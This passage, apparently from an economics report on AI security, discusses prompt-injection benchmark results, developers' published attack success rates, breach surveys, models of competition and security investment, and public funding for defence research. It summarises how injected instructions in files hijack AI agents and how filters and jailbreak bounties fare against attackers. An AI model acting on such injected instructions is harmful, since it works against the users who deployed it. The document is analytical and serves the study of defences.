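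Nguyen and colleagues warn against doing so, because a spending limit had cut that model's runs short. An agent that stops early may never reach the poisoned file, or may read it and run out of money before acting on it, and the test then records a failed attack. The 3.2 per cent figure also came from an AI judge that read a record of each run. Automatic checks for concrete damage, such as altered credentials, put the rate at 11.4 per cent, which moves the model from first place to seventh. People who reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts found that it tended to miss successful attacks.

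A model can also look robust because it is incompetent. On the automatic checks, the old GPT-3.5-Turbo model had one of the lowest attack success rates, 7.5 per cent, but it completed fewer than one in five ordinary tasks. Ordinary use tells a buyer little about security either. When GPT-5 was under attack, it finished the user's task in 94 per cent of runs, and the attack succeeded in about 26 per cent. In many of the successful attacks, then, the user would have received the work she asked for and had no reason to look further. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* says that users can't protect themselves from an attack they can't see, though the company sells monitoring and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

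Even a well-run comparison of models may not hold when the software around them changes. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in their own simple setup and repeated them with the same models in two commercial coding tools. Only 22 per cent succeeded again, and the researchers caution that the ranking of models may also change between setups. Some of the drop could be due to chance, since Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks fail when repeated on the same model. Rankings can also depend on the form of the test. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking and security company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that models ranked differently when tested with single messages than with longer conversations.

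INFUSE also compared some protections that a deployer might add, using a selection of cases where agents were especially vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 58 per cent of the time with no defence, about 44 per cent with either of two filters designed for chatbots, and 14 per cent with a written warning added to the agent's instructions. A deployer that installed a filter and felt safe would have done much worse than one that wrote a few sentences at almost no cost, which is roughly the market for security products that Anderson described. But INFUSE's attacks weren't adapted to the defences, and two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke more than 95 per cent of the time also worked by changing the text around the material a model reads. The warning might do no better against an attacker who had time to work on it.

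Testers can measure robustness well enough to tell a strong model from a weak one if they report the attacker, the number of attempts, the surrounding software and the date. A large company with a security team can use those details, but a small firm that wants a single score to weigh against the price will often get a misleading one.

### What developers publish

Developers have started to compete on these figures. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4.6 listed attack success rates by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards in use. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent.

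Anthropic used to only disclose such results, but now it promotes them. In June, it announced that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection test. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had improved most at resisting prompt injection, among the areas covered by Anthropic's safety tests for agents. The "less than 1 per cent" for recent Gemini models comes from a safety report that Google published in October, so at least two leading developers now publish such figures.

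This is good evidence for the market view, because no developer would advertise its resistance to prompt injection unless it thought customers cared. Publication can also spread without a regulator. Once the most robust developer publishes its results, buyers may suspect the others of hiding something, so the second-best developer gains by publishing too, then the third, until only the worst has not published. In the earlier example of ten look-alike assistants, a developer able to prove its protection was real could charge up to $50 more and recover its $30 cost.

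The process depends on buyers reading the figures and being able to compare them. Anthropic's 78.6 per cent success rate for attackers over 20 attempts is unflattering, which suggests that it isn't publishing only good news. But a developer that tests its own model chooses the attackers, the number of attempts and the setting. Another developer could report a first-attempt rate of 15 per cent and look much better than Anthropic, although Anthropic's own first-attempt rate is 17.8 per cent. Buyers can't calculate the 20-attempt rate from the first-attempt rate, because the attempts evidently weren't independent. If they had been, a 17.8 per cent chance on each attempt would have produced a success rate of about 98 per cent by the 20th.

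Shared tests solve some of this, but Anderson's worry about who pays applies to them too. Developers supported the competition, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote its report. This resembles the Common Criteria, where vendors paid for their own evaluations. However, the competition's participants earned money by breaking models, so they had a reason to look for faults that an evaluator chosen by the vendor has a reason to overlook.

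Developers may also choose what to publish based on what buyers fear. A company choosing an assistant will want figures on prompt injection more than on how easily strangers can misuse the model against somebody else. Better information therefore leads customers to pay for the security that protects them, but it doesn't reduce the losses of outsiders.

### What deployers check

Not long ago, most deployers could not have used information about a system's security. Researchers at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In 2022, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *"Why do so?"* and found that the number of defences a firm had depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought it was to become a target. This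 fits the market argument that firms respond to their own risks, but they could all still be doing too little.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) suggests that checking has quickly become more common. The share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37 per cent in its 2025 survey to 64 per cent in 2026. Roughly a third still had no process. Forty per cent of organisations review their tools periodically, while 24 per cent check them only once, which is much less useful because scores go out of date so fast.

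A rise of 27 percentage points in a year suggests that buyers do care. The survey can't show why it happened, though, and new laws, insurers' questionnaires and customers' demands could all have contributed. The headline figures also don't distinguish companies that hire people to attack a product from those that only collect the developer's marketing material. Respondents mostly reported worries about their own organisations. Data leaks through generative AI were the leading concern for 34 per cent, up from 22 per cent a year earlier.

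Figures on breaches come mainly from IBM (2026), which sponsors an annual study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20 per cent reported a breach of an AI model or application, compared with 13 per cent in the previous edition. Because every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, the figure does not measure how common AI breaches are among organisations in general. The increase might reflect worse security, but it would also appear if the same organisations were simply using more AI.

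Of the organisations with an AI breach, 92 per cent lacked proper access controls for AI, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). This sounds damning, but it means little without knowing how many of the other organisations lacked them too. IBM also reports that only 40 per cent of the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures refer to the same controls, and a fifth of the organisations had an AI breach, the rates can be worked out:

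- without access controls, 0.2 × 0.92 / 0.6, or about 31 per cent, had an AI breach
- with access controls, 0.2 × 0.08 / 0.4, or 4 per cent, had one.

Access controls can't account for all of this large difference. Organisations that have them are probably more careful in other ways, and the two questions may have used different definitions. Even so, the difference fits the earlier argument that cheap protection around a model often improves security more than making the model itself more robust. IBM found similar incident rates whether organisations used open-source models or bought from a vendor. The most common causes of AI breaches were compromised software connected to the model and badly configured cloud services, at 27 per cent each.

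Breaches that involved prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Only about 120 of the organisations had an AI breach, so the prompt injection average probably rests on a few dozen cases. Across all breaches, most of the cost came from detecting and dealing with the breach and from lost business, which the organisation itself bears. If organisations with that much of their own money at stake went without basic access controls, externalities can't be the main reason. They may not have known the risk, or may have known it and put off the work.

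Some of them may even have been right to take the risk. In the example from the first section, the appliance maker still faces a 5 per cent chance of a breach when it spends the amount that is best for society. Among 1,000 such companies, 50 would suffer a breach. A study of those 50 would find a weakness in each, but it would be wrong to conclude that they had spent too little. To show that a company had underspent, a researcher would have to estimate how much loss another dollar of defence would have prevented, and breach studies don't collect the data for that.

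IBM also sells security products, and its page about the findings advertises several of them. Anderson's remark about vendors who talk threats up applies here. A company that sells tools for protecting data and controlling access also has a commercial interest in the finding that the problems lie in data and access. The finding may still be true, and the other evidence on permissions supports it. But buyers get much of their information about AI security from firms with something to sell, including Cisco and Gray Swan.

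The study does show that firms respond to news as well as to experience. In IBM's initial survey, 64 per cent of the breached organisations planned to raise security spending because of the breach. Of the 456 that answered a follow-up in May 2026, 85 per cent planned to do so after learning about the most advanced AI models' ability to attack computer systems. Firms may not carry out these plans. If they do, their spending will depend partly on which threats make the news, which could lead to too much defence against some attacks as easily as too little against others.

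If the main weaknesses lie in permissions and connected software, deployers may not need to know exactly how robust a model is, because they can inspect and fix those other parts themselves. Their customers can't inspect the system, though. Someone who books a hotel through a travel company's assistant can't find out which files the assistant can open, or whether anyone tested it before it went live. She can compare prices, so she will probably choose a travel company on price.

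## Does competition make firms spend more on security, or less?

If customers choose a travel company on price, competition gives it little reason to improve security and may even push it to spend less. There are two opposite intuitions about how competition affects security spending in general. One is that firms compete on whatever buyers care about, so a firm with a safer product wins customers and the others have to catch up. The other is that the first firm to launch gets the customers, so rivals cut testing short to launch sooner.

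*Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents a model in which the software firm that offers its customers more value releases its product earlier and with more bugs, then spends more on patches to fix them. This comparison counts value to customers, but a flaw can also hurt other people before the firm patches it.

### Two firms and their attackers

A detailed analysis of the first intuition comes from de Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*. Two firms sell rival products, and each customer has some preference for one of them that has nothing to do with security. Each firm chooses a level of protection σ, from 0 (it fixes no flaws) to 1 (it fixes them all), at a cost of kσ²/2. An attacker strikes if the expected takings exceed the cost of trying, and a successful attack yields h for each of the target's customers. A firm with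 a share n of all customers therefore suffers, on average,

h(1 − σ)²n

successful attacks. The term (1 − σ) is squared because protection makes each attempt less likely to succeed and also discourages attackers from trying. The number rises with n because a larger firm is a richer target. Each success costs the firm Δ and each of its customers L. A fraction μ of customers can see how well each firm protects itself and take this into account. The others ignore the risk but suffer the same losses.

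The firms choose their protection, then their prices, and then customers choose a firm. The best level of protection for society is

σ = h(L + 2Δ)/[2k + h(L + 2Δ)],

but firms that charge prices choose

σ = h(4Δ − μL)/[6k + h(4Δ − μL)].

If h, k, Δ and L all equal 1, the best level is 0.6, at which each firm suffers 0.08 successful attacks. The table shows what the firms do instead when customers' attachment to their preferred product also equals 1.

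| Customers aware of security | Protection | Successful attacks per firm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.18 | 1.36 |
| Half | 0.37 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| All | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1.89 |

Part of the shortfall is an externality, since a firm doesn't bear all of its customers' losses. The rest comes from the effect of security on prices. Each extra customer makes a firm a more attractive target, which adds to its expected damage from attacks. Better protection reduces this added damage, so the firm can afford to charge less, and its rival has to respond. The effect is stronger when customers worry that a growing firm will attract attackers, because a price cut then wins fewer of them. Better protection reduces that worry, so price cuts become more effective and both firms charge less. Each firm foresees this and holds back on protection to keep prices high.

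Setting L to zero isolates the price effect, because attacks then harm only the firms themselves. The best level of security for society is now 0.5, but the firms still choose 0.4. In the model, this effect makes firms that charge prices always underinvest in security, whatever the other values are.

The table also shows that better-informed customers get less protection and pay more for it, which weakens the case for relying on published test results to fix the market. That result depends on the assumption that everyone buys from one of the two firms, so better security only moves customers between them. When de Cornière and Taylor let a safer product attract people who would otherwise have bought nothing, greater customer awareness could raise security investment, although in their examples investment stayed below the best level.

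Competition affects ordinary quality, such as a program's speed, differently from security. In a comparable model, firms invest more in quality as more buyers notice it, because a faster program doesn't make price cuts more effective. So our experience of competition improving products may be a poor guide to its effect on security.

The number of firms also matters. A monopolist that serves the whole market chooses the right level of security, because it can charge customers for the losses it spares them. Adding a second firm makes incentives worse, but adding a third improves them, because each firm's protection then has less effect on its rivals' prices.

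### Products paid for by advertising

A firm funded by advertising has no price to keep high. It earns a fixed amount R from each user, and protection helps it to take aware users from its rival. The firm gains R from each user who switches, but society gains almost nothing, because the rival loses the same amount. The firms overinvest if

μ[R − 4hk²(L + Δ)/(2k + h(L + 2Δ))²] > τ − b,

where τ measures how strongly users prefer one product for other reasons, and b how much they benefit from sharing it with other users. With the earlier values and τ − b = 1, this becomes μ(R − 0.32) > 1. If half of the users are aware of security, the firms do too much once R exceeds 2.32. If only a tenth are aware, R has to exceed 10.32.

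Since most users of free products probably know little about security, de Cornière and Taylor expect firms to overinvest only where the products are very similar. A free chatbot supported by advertising would meet that condition if users saw little difference between it and its rivals. A developer that sells access to businesses has buyers who can judge security better, but because it charges a price, in this model it invests too little in security. Correcting the two kinds of firm would therefore require different fines.

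The model leaves out harm to anyone who isn't a customer. Including that harm would raise the best level of protection, so some of the apparent overinvestment would disappear.

### How quickly rivals repair their software

Researchers have tested the link between competition and security by measuring how long software vendors take to release a patch. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used data from 2000 to 2003 on flaws shared by several vendors. It found that vendors respond both to rivals and to firms in other markets that share a flaw. According to de Cornière and Taylor, the study shows that competition speeds up patching.

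Vendors also respond to firms in other markets, which suggests that competition for customers isn't their only motive. When one vendor publishes a patch, attackers may learn about the flaw from it, which puts pressure on every other vendor with the same flaw to fix it.

Web browser publishers, however, patched flaws more slowly when they faced more competition. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) studied 586 cases from 2007 to 2016 in which a publisher learned of a flaw and patched it. Publishers released patches about five days earlier when they had one competitor fewer. The difference was smaller for dominant publishers, those with a market share above 40 or 50 per cent. A later version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), found the same pattern in data from 2009 to 2018.

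Jo's explanation leaves out prices because browsers are free and publishers earn money from users' searches. In it, users divide themselves among n browsers in proportion to how secure each one is. Each publisher then chooses a level of security proportional to √(n − 1)/n. This value is zero for a monopolist, which has no rivals to take users from. It rises to 0.50 with two publishers, then falls to 0.47 with three and 0.40 with five, because each has a smaller share of users to gain.

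The browser data can't test the first half of that prediction, because the market never came close to having a single publisher. About three quarters of the cases concern Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the result depends heavily on how one company behaved as its rivals came and went, even though Jo allows for the severity of each flaw, the age of the software and a trend over time.

Neither study measures how many flaws a product had at launch. In the 2003 model by Arora and colleagues, a firm may patch quickly because it launched early with more bugs, so fast patching is weak evidence of a secure product.

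### Racing to release

A race to launch can reduce testing even if the firm bears every loss from an attack. Suppose another week of testing would prevent $12 million of expected losses, all of them the developer's own. The delay would cost the developer $20 million in profit because some customers won't wait, but $15 million of that would go to a rival. Ignoring the inconvenience to customers, the delay would cost the two firms together only $5 million, so the testing is worth doing. The developer skips it because its own $20 million loss from the delay exceeds the $12 million it would save.

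Competing for a rival's customers led firms to do too much for security in the advertising model, but here it leads them to do too little. Which effect is stronger depends on whether customers respond more to security or to the release date. If both developers tested for the extra week, neither would lose customers to the other, so each might welcome a rule or agreement requiring both to do so.

There is plenty of evidence that AI developers are racing each other. According to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*, ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, and the main US developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models and variants. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing as both prepare to go public. OpenAI set its model to work on a famous mathematics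 problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be incompatible with safety.

It is much harder to establish whether the race has shortened security testing. A developer could release more models without testing each one less, by hiring more testers or automating the work. To show that competition was responsible, a researcher would need to know how long developers tested each model, how many attacks they tried, and whether both figures fell when a rival was about to launch. Insiders' opinions can't replace those figures, though insiders are well placed to notice the pressure.

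*New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after a preview limited to "trusted partners" while assessors examined what the model could do. The US government had asked for the restriction, and it had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking ability. These cases show that delay is possible even in a race, but they are poor evidence for relying on the market because the government prompted the delay. The assessments also concerned the models' capabilities, and a model can pass such a check while remaining easy to hijack.

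Outsiders would have trouble noticing if a developer cut its testing. AI, unlike restaurants or aviation, has no universal standards for safety and security tests, says Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK AI Security Institute, according to América TeVé's *Anthropic y OpenAI alertan sobre la seguridad de IA*. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, says the companies are promising to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators. América TeVé also reports that OpenAI has talked to Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development, and a developer would have less need for such talks if it could safely slow down alone.

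Competition does seem to encourage some kinds of testing. As the previous section described, Anthropic now advertises its models' resistance to prompt injection, and a developer can't advertise a score without running the test. Races are probably a greater threat to tests that customers don't ask about than to tests that help sell the product.

### When competitors share a developer

Many AI products depend on both a developer and a deployer. An earlier section used Tsoy's model to show that bargaining can leave the developer with too little reason to invest. The model also shows the effect of competition among deployers. The developer first chooses how many safety training examples to use, then bargains over a fee with each deployer. Each deployer then adds its own examples, and finally they all decide how much to sell.

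A deployer's own examples suit its product better, so n of the developer's examples are worth only n^ρ of the deployer's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If a deployer adds k examples, accidents add b/(k + n^ρ)^β to its cost per unit sold, where b is the size of the problem and β is how quickly training reduces it. The curve has the same shape as one of Gordon and Loeb's. Only deployers pay for accidents, so the developer invests only because a safer model earns higher fees.

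The model is easiest to follow backwards, starting with the deployers. Once the fees are settled, each deployer adds examples until the last one saves only as much as it costs. Suppose this happens at a total of 100, and ρ is ½. If the developer has used 400 examples, they are worth 20 of a deployer's own, so each deployer adds 80. If the developer uses 2,500, they are worth 50, and each deployer adds only 50. The total is still 100, so the products are no safer. The developer's extra work saves the deployers money, but it makes the products safer only beyond 10,000 examples.

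Even when training would save deployers more than it costs, the developer may earn too little from it to go ahead. Suppose a round of training would cost the developer $30,000 and save each of five deployers $10,000, or $50,000 in total. The developer has to pay for the training before it negotiates fees with the deployers. If each negotiation splits the saving equally, its fees go up by only $25,000, so it doesn't do the training.

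The developer's investment also depends on the kind of fee it charges. In the earlier example, it charged a flat subscription and invested a quarter of what would maximise the industry's profit. With five deployers whose products are fairly similar (0.8 on the scale below), it would invest only about an eighth if it instead charged by the token, a small piece of text that the model processes. A fee that rises with use makes each sale more expensive for the deployer and helps its rivals, so every dollar the developer collects reduces the deployer's profit by about $1.41. Deployers therefore resist such fees more strongly than flat ones.

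Competition pushes deployers the other way, since the chance to take business from rivals leads them to train more than would be best for the industry's total profit. Tsoy also compares them with a broader benchmark, market welfare, which adds the benefit that consumers get from the products. Deployers exceed this benchmark when

γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2,

where m is the number of deployers and γ is the similarity of their products, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones.

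Deployers overshoot when γ²(n − 1) + γ exceeds 2, where n is the number of deployers. At γ = 0.8, five deployers overshoot, because the sum is 0.64 × 4 + 0.8 = 3.36. Two deployers never overshoot for any γ below 1, because γ² + γ stays below 2; at γ = 0.8 it is 1.44. At γ = 0.5, overshooting takes at least eight deployers.

The table compares the deployers' choices with both benchmarks when γ = 0.8, β = 1, and deployers still add some training of their own. Levels are scaled so that the level two deployers choose equals 100.

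| Deployers | Safety training per product | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
| 3 | 92 | 60 | 91 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |

The five deployers' products have less safety training than the two deployers' products, even though the five exceed the benchmark and the two fall short of it. Each of the five sells less, so it gains less from lowering its accident costs and does less training. The benchmark falls even faster than the training does, which is why the five exceed it. With many more deployers, the level of training can rise again, because the developer collects a fee from each of them and may eventually find it profitable to do all the training itself.

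The overshoot can disappear once welfare includes the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which market welfare omits. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix. If training can prevent all of it, the overshoot among five deployers disappears once accidents cause consumers more than about 22 cents in uncompensated losses for every dollar they cost the deployer. Losses to third parties would have the same effect. But if training can't prevent most of the harm, the best level of training may fall, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms would sell more of them and cause more of the harm that training can't prevent.

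The model also excludes catastrophic risks, and its main version has only one developer. Tsoy expects that adding more developers would lower the fees without changing anyone's investment. But in that extension developers compete for deployers without racing to release a model first, so the extension can't show whether such races reduce testing.

### What rules would change

Tsoy uses the same model to compare several policies, assuming that a regulator can enforce them perfectly. A minimum standard for finished products has no effect if the deployers already meet it. A higher standard makes the deployers train more and never makes the developer train less. However, in a related model by Laufer and colleagues with a single deployer, a weak standard can backfire. If the standard is too strict, deployers may stop using the developer's model.

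A minimum standard for the developer can raise the industry's profit, because one firm's training replaces work that every deployer would otherwise repeat. The standard doesn't necessarily make the products safer. In the example above, requiring the developer to use 2,500 examples would leave the total at 100.

Fines for accidents lead to more training, but they lower profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Moving existing liability from deployers to the developer changes neither safety nor profits, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees. Coase would have predicted something close to this for firms that already have a contract.

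Subsidies raise training and profits, but someone has to pay for them. A subsidy makes products safer only if it goes to deployers while they still do some of the training, or to the developer once it does all of it. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could recover part of the developer's subsidy by taxing the firms that benefit, which would achieve what the firms' separate negotiations failed to.

### Sending attackers next door

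Neither Tsoy nor de Cornière and Taylor consider where attackers go after giving up on a firm. De Cornière and Taylor leave this out deliberately, reasoning that attackers can choose among so many firms in other markets that few would turn to the direct rival. That may be true, but an attacker who moves to another market still hurts somebody there.

Suppose an attacker can rob only one of two identical banks, and would take $10 million. If neither bank has extra protection, each has an even chance of being robbed and expects to lose $5 million. Either bank can spend $1 million to make itself the harder target. If one does, the other is certain to lose the full $10 million, so it buys the same protection. The attacker then has no reason to prefer either bank and still robs one of them, so the banks have spent $2 million in total without reducing their combined loss from robbery.

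No bank would gain by giving up its protection alone. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network security and contagion*, found the same incentive in a model where the attacker picks the location that will do the most damage. When one member of a network invests more, the attack shifts elsewhere, which gives each member an additional reason to overinvest.

In real networks, a firm's security can also protect its neighbours. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) models people or firms that hold one another's confidential information, so a breach at one also harms others. When attackers choose their targets, these people or firms can invest too much in security or too little. They overinvest when they depend little on each other, for example because they seldom share information. Two companies whose AI agents can access each other's files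 are therefore more likely to underinvest than two that share no information.

Displacement also requires attackers to choose between firms. An attacker who can automate attempts against every firm at once doesn't have to choose, so a firm that protects itself doesn't divert attacks to the others. AI is making attacks easier to automate, which probably weakens the argument that firms spend too much on defence.

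Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that firms can overspend on private defence and still underspend on detecting attacks together. The formal part of the argument concerns one organisation with N places to attack, such as email, cloud accounts and employees' laptops. It compares how much a little more AI helps the attacker with how much it helps the defender. Suppose that the defender's ability to process warnings is spread evenly over the N places, and that with only one place AI would help the defender twice as much. At the start of the contest, the ratio of the attacker's advantage to the defender's is then

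N/{2[1 + c(N − 1)]},

where c is how far a warning in one place helps to detect attacks in the others. A ratio above 1 favours the attacker. With ten places and no shared warnings, it is 5. If c is 0.1, it falls to about 2.6, and with full sharing it is 0.5, the same as for a single place.

An organisation can connect its own warnings, but some attack campaigns can be detected only with data from many organisations. A firm that contributes its data to shared detection bears the cost and receives only part of the benefit, so Bono expects firms to share too little. Bono acknowledges that this conclusion goes beyond the formal model, which has only one defender. The claim that firms buy too much private defence also concerns many defenders, so it is not a result of that model either.

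If the argument is right, total security spending is a misleading measure of how well the market works. The banks could both be protected without spending more in total if they moved the wasted $2 million into joint detection. A large developer is well placed to provide similar shared detection for its own customers, because it can see attacks on thousands of deployers and charge for the protection. It has much less reason to warn a competing developer, whose customers it would like to win.

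## Who pays for research on defences, and who should?

A developer that discovers a better defence faces much the same choice as one that detects an attack: whether to tell other developers, which would help their customers as well as its own. When a firm buys a filter, it protects its own system and the next firm has to pay again, but once someone has paid for a discovery, any number of firms can use it. Suppose a new way of stopping prompt injection would cost $10 million to find and would save each of 1,000 deployers $50,000. The research would save $50 million in total, five times its cost, but no single deployer would spend more than $50,000 on it.

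### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Economists call published knowledge a public good because one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that profit-seeking firms would therefore do too little basic research, since much of its value goes to other people. He expected large firms with many products to do more of it than small ones, because they are more likely to have a use for whatever they discover.

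Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), added that ideas are hard to sell, because a buyer can't tell what an idea is worth until she has heard it, and by then she has it for nothing. A start-up selling a new defence to a large developer faces this problem, since the developer will want to know how the defence works before paying for it. The start-up could keep the method secret or patent it, but then fewer people would use something that costs nothing to share. Secrecy also harms security, because outsiders can't look for flaws. Nasr and colleagues could break 12 defences partly because the inventors had published them.

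The shortfall can be worked out in the same way as for defence spending. Let I be the amount spent on research and V(I) its value to everyone, with each further dollar adding less than the one before. If the firm that pays captures a share s of that value, it chooses I to maximise sV(I) − I. It stops when

sV'(I) = 1,

that is, when its share of the value of the last dollar of research equals the dollar it cost. Society would go on until V'(I) = 1. Take V(I) = 20√I, in millions of dollars, as an illustration. Society's condition is 10/√I = 1, so the right amount is $100 million. The firm spends $100 million times s².

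| Share of the value the firm captures | Firm spends | Value to everyone, less the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100m | $100m |
| 90% | $81m | $99m |
| 50% | $25m | $75m |
| 25% | $6.25m | $43.75m |
| 10% | $1m | $19m |

A firm that captures half of the benefit does a quarter of the optimal amount of research but produces three quarters of the possible net gain, because the first dollars spent bring the largest gains. On this curve, the market does well when one firm captures most of the benefit and very badly when no firm captures more than a tenth.

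Having more firms doesn't necessarily lead to more research on defences. Suppose three developers capture 50, 25 and 10 per cent of the value of this research, and each can use whatever the others find. Once the first has spent $25 million, another dollar of research is worth $2 in total, but only 50 cents to the second developer and 20 cents to the third. Neither spends anything, because each would get back less than it spent. In practice, the smaller developers would probably do some research, since a firm often needs its own researchers to understand and adapt what others have published.

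Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated the gap between what research in general returns to society and what it returns to the company that does it in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), using data on US companies from 1981 to 2001. Other firms learn from a company's research but may also lose sales to that company, and the study found that the learning effect was much larger. The estimated return was about 55 per cent to society and 21 per cent to the company, so the company captured somewhat less than two fifths of the value of its last dollar of research spending. These figures don't measure research on defending machine learning. The gap for that research could be wider, because researchers publish so much of the work and code is easy to copy, or narrower, because a handful of developers serve a large part of the market.

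### What companies bring

Apart from their financial stake, the best argument for leaving research to companies is that they see attacks first and control the models. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign in its own usage records, which no university can access. It also made classifiers that need less computation because they reuse calculations made inside the guarded model, and outsiders can't build such a defence for a model they can only query. Matthew Marge manages the US government's newest research programme in this area. In its launch statement from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), he similarly credits companies with the large models and computing power, and universities with deep research and training future talent.

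A large developer's share of the benefit is less clear. Suppose a developer has 40 per cent of the market and can recover, through higher prices, half of what a new defence saves its customers. If its rivals' customers gain in proportion, s is 0.2. If half of the harm prevented would have fallen on people who aren't customers of any developer, s drops to 0.1. On the curve above, that developer spends $1 million when $100 million would be best. A bigger market share would improve its incentive but leave customers with fewer alternatives.

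Companies publish a good deal of defensive research. Anthropic described its classifiers in enough detail for others to copy the approach, and Google DeepMind explained how it trained Gemini to ignore injected instructions. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, has worked on detecting backdoors in models by analysing the models' behaviour. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* calls such techniques promising but not yet reliable across all models. A company may publish to attract researchers, reassure buyers or have other people check its work. Publishing may also help rivals little if they would need years to apply the idea to their own models.

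Companies also pay outsiders to test their defences. When Anthropic tested a prototype of its first classifiers, it offered invited participants up to $15,000 for a single method that would get past the prototype on all ten forbidden questions. Such a bounty is an efficient way to find holes in a particular product, since the company pays only for success. But participants earn the money by breaking the defence, so the bounty gives them no reason to spend a year working out why it broke or how to build a better kind.

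These examples show that companies fund defensive research, including some that helps their competitors, but not whether they fund enough of it. Developers seldom publish their total spending on such research.

### What AI Forge will pay for

The US government thinks companies neglect some important problems. In June 2026, the NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, launched AI Forge, a programme of university research on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them robust to attack. Their partner is a centre at NIST that works on AI standards. The programme's founding report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, argues that AI for national security has needs that "lack immediate commercial payoff", so industry underfunds them. The report gives no spending figures to support this.

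The report poses five problems in adversarial robustness. The first is to limit the damage from poisoned training data when nobody can check all of it, for example by proving a bound on how far a suspect batch can change the model. The second is to defend against attackers that learn from each attempt, including AI systems that can send thousands of probes a second. The stated aim is to raise the attacker's costs, much as in Ebel and Mitra's model of deterrence. The third is to keep groups of AI agents working after an enemy has taken over some of them. The fourth is to help a model that keeps learning while in use distinguish a real change in the world from data that an attacker has planted. The fifth is to develop tests credible enough for officials to rely on when they certify a system.

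The argument about missing payoff fits some of these problems better than others. Every company that sells a language model has reason to care about poisoned data and persistent attackers, and several already work on both. But few commercial customers need a group of agents that can carry on after an enemy has captured part of it. The argument is also limited to "immediate" payoff. DARPA and the NSF call the research "pre-competitive", which suggests they expect companies to want the results eventually.

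The list came from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and senior AI officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Agreement among so many experts is some evidence that the problems are real. It is weaker evidence that private money won't solve them, because the agencies and the companies both gain if taxpayers fund the work. On its programme page, DARPA tells companies that AI Forge lets them "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent".

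MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission* puts the programme at $40 million. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), which asked universities to describe their abilities, gives a planned range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project. The first round had a limit of $1.5 million per project, including labour and overheads, according to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. At that limit, $40 million would pay for 26 projects across all the programme's subjects, before any spending on administration or computing. If a third were about robustness, that would be eight or nine projects.

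Only US universities and military academies may lead a project, and each may propose one per round. Projects last 12 months. Teams list the computing they need separately from the $1.5 million, and in the first round they get cloud access to models and computing. Teams are expected to release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use it, including companies that want to sell it. This avoids the secrecy Arrow objected to, because the government pays for the work in advance and nobody has to restrict its use to recover the cost. Nearly 130 universities answered the request. In August 2026, the site listed no active projects or results.

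### Earlier public money

DARPA had funded this kind of research before. DARPA's *GARD* describes a programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, that set out to find the theoretical basis for defences that work against broad categories of attack. Existing defences worked only against particular ones. Its researchers came from IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, the non-profit MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies. They produced several free tools:

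- Armory, a virtual testbed for running repeatable evaluations of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for attacking and defending a developer's own models
- APRICOT, a dataset for testing whether printed patches can fool systems that detect objects in real scenes
- a set of "test dummies" from Google Research, each of which represents a common approach to building defences.

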